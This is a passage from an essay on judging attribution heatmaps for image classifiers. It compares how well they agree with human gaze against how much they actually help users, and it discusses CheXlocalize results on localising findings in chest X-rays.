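But a readable map may not match what people expect. Ayyar and colleagues measure this match by comparing maps with records of where people looked or pointed with a mouse, though they did not test whether closer agreement helps anyone. A map can also agree with human gaze without being specific to a class. RFEM, the simpler of the two versions of their method, gives the same map for every class, as attention rollout does. Yet on 284 photographs of Mexican buildings, it agreed with human gaze better than Grad-CAM and AttnLRP, a recent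 form of relevance propagation, on all four measures.

A user trying to decide whether a building is "colonial" or "modern" would get the same RFEM map for both labels. The map may show which parts of the building the network attends to, and the user may find it sensible, but it can't help them choose between the labels. Ranking methods by plausibility alone would put RFEM ahead of methods whose maps depend on the class.

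Ayyar and colleagues also report perturbation tests, in which the version that uses class information did well. On the buildings, it had the best deletion score and the best agreement with gaze, so a method can do well on both. The two measures diverged slightly on 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes, where AttnLRP had the best deletion score by a small margin but predicted people's main points of interest no better than chance. Its correlation with the whole map of human attention, however, was nearly the highest of the seven methods. Whether an explanation counts as plausible therefore depends on the formula used to compare it with human attention, which makes plausibility an awkward criterion to put first.

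A map may also be more useful when it differs from human attention. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents an attribution method for vision-language models, shows two cases where the model answered correctly although its map differed in this way. In one, the map highlights the surface and lines of a sports court, while people looked at the players. If the map is correct, users can learn something from it that they would not have guessed, and they might realise that the model could fail on an unfamiliar court. A plausibility score would still rate the map as a bad explanation.

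The opposite case, in which the model is wrong but the map neatly covers the main object, is more dangerous because the map encourages people to accept the error, as happened with the adversarial dogs. Mohseni and colleagues cite work by Schneider and colleagues in which explanations that misrepresented the model misled people into accepting wrong predictions. It seems better to require that maps be readable, then choose among the readable ones by how much they improve people's decisions.

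### When location is what the user needs

In radiology, the user may want the location itself. If a program reports a nodule, the doctor needs to know where to look, and a map that marks the nodule shows them, even if the classifier based its output on something else. An overlap score then directly measures the quality that matters, and most of the difficulties about correctness no longer apply. A doctor could even use an accurate map from a medical vision-language model that failed an occlusion test, as long as they treated it as a pointer to the finding rather than the reason for the model's answer.

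The CheXlocalize team made such a comparison in 2022, scoring seven attribution methods and the second group of radiologists against the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best of the automatic methods. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24% lower than the second group's, and its pointing-game hit rate was 29% lower.

The gap varied widely between findings. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's IoU was 76% lower than the radiologists'. For consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), its IoU was more than twice theirs, although Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the radiologists' hit rate on any finding. Even experts often disagree about where these findings end, and the radiologists' best average IoU was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. Two radiologists may point at the same spot but draw different outlines around it,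 so the CheXlocalize team recommends reporting both IoU and hit rate. The radiologists beat Qiu's later position controls on more findings than the maps did. These controls are a further reason not to read any of these scores on a scale that starts at zero.

Good classification did not guarantee good localisation. The classifier detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUC of 0.97, but its Grad-CAM maps had an IoU of only 0.16 with them. The team could not tell whether the classifier was using the wrong evidence or Grad-CAM was showing that evidence inaccurately. Someone trying to explain the classifier would need to know which, but the map is inadequate either way for a doctor who only wants to find the tube.

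The maps were worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which the team thinks may be due to Grad-CAM's coarse grid. This limits their usefulness more than the averages suggest, because radiologists can easily overlook a small nodule but hardly need help finding an enlarged heart. A method could raise its average overlap by outlining hearts more accurately without helping radiologists any more than before.

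Overlap also tended to be higher when the classifier was more confident, and the team suggests that maps may be safer to use in those cases. Part of this relationship comes from the scoring, because the team replaced a map with an empty one whenever the classifier's probability fell below a cut-off. Higher confidence was associated with better localisation for only four of the ten findings when the team used the pointing game, which needs no cut-off, and included only cases where the finding was present.

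The usefulness of a classifier's heatmap also depends on how well other methods find the same thing. In Arun and colleagues' study, networks trained on annotated X-rays located pneumothorax and pneumonia better than any attribution method tested. A hospital that needs only the location, and has enough annotations to train such a network, has little reason to use an explanation method.

A map that locates a finding accurately may still not improve a doctor's work. The CheXlocalize team measured how well the maps matched the outlines and noted that the maps' effect on users remained underexplored. Measuring that effect would require radiologists to read X-rays with and without the maps while researchers recorded missed findings, false alarms and reading time. Researchers should report the results for small nodules separately, because a map could help most with these and Grad-CAM's localisation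 of them was weakest.
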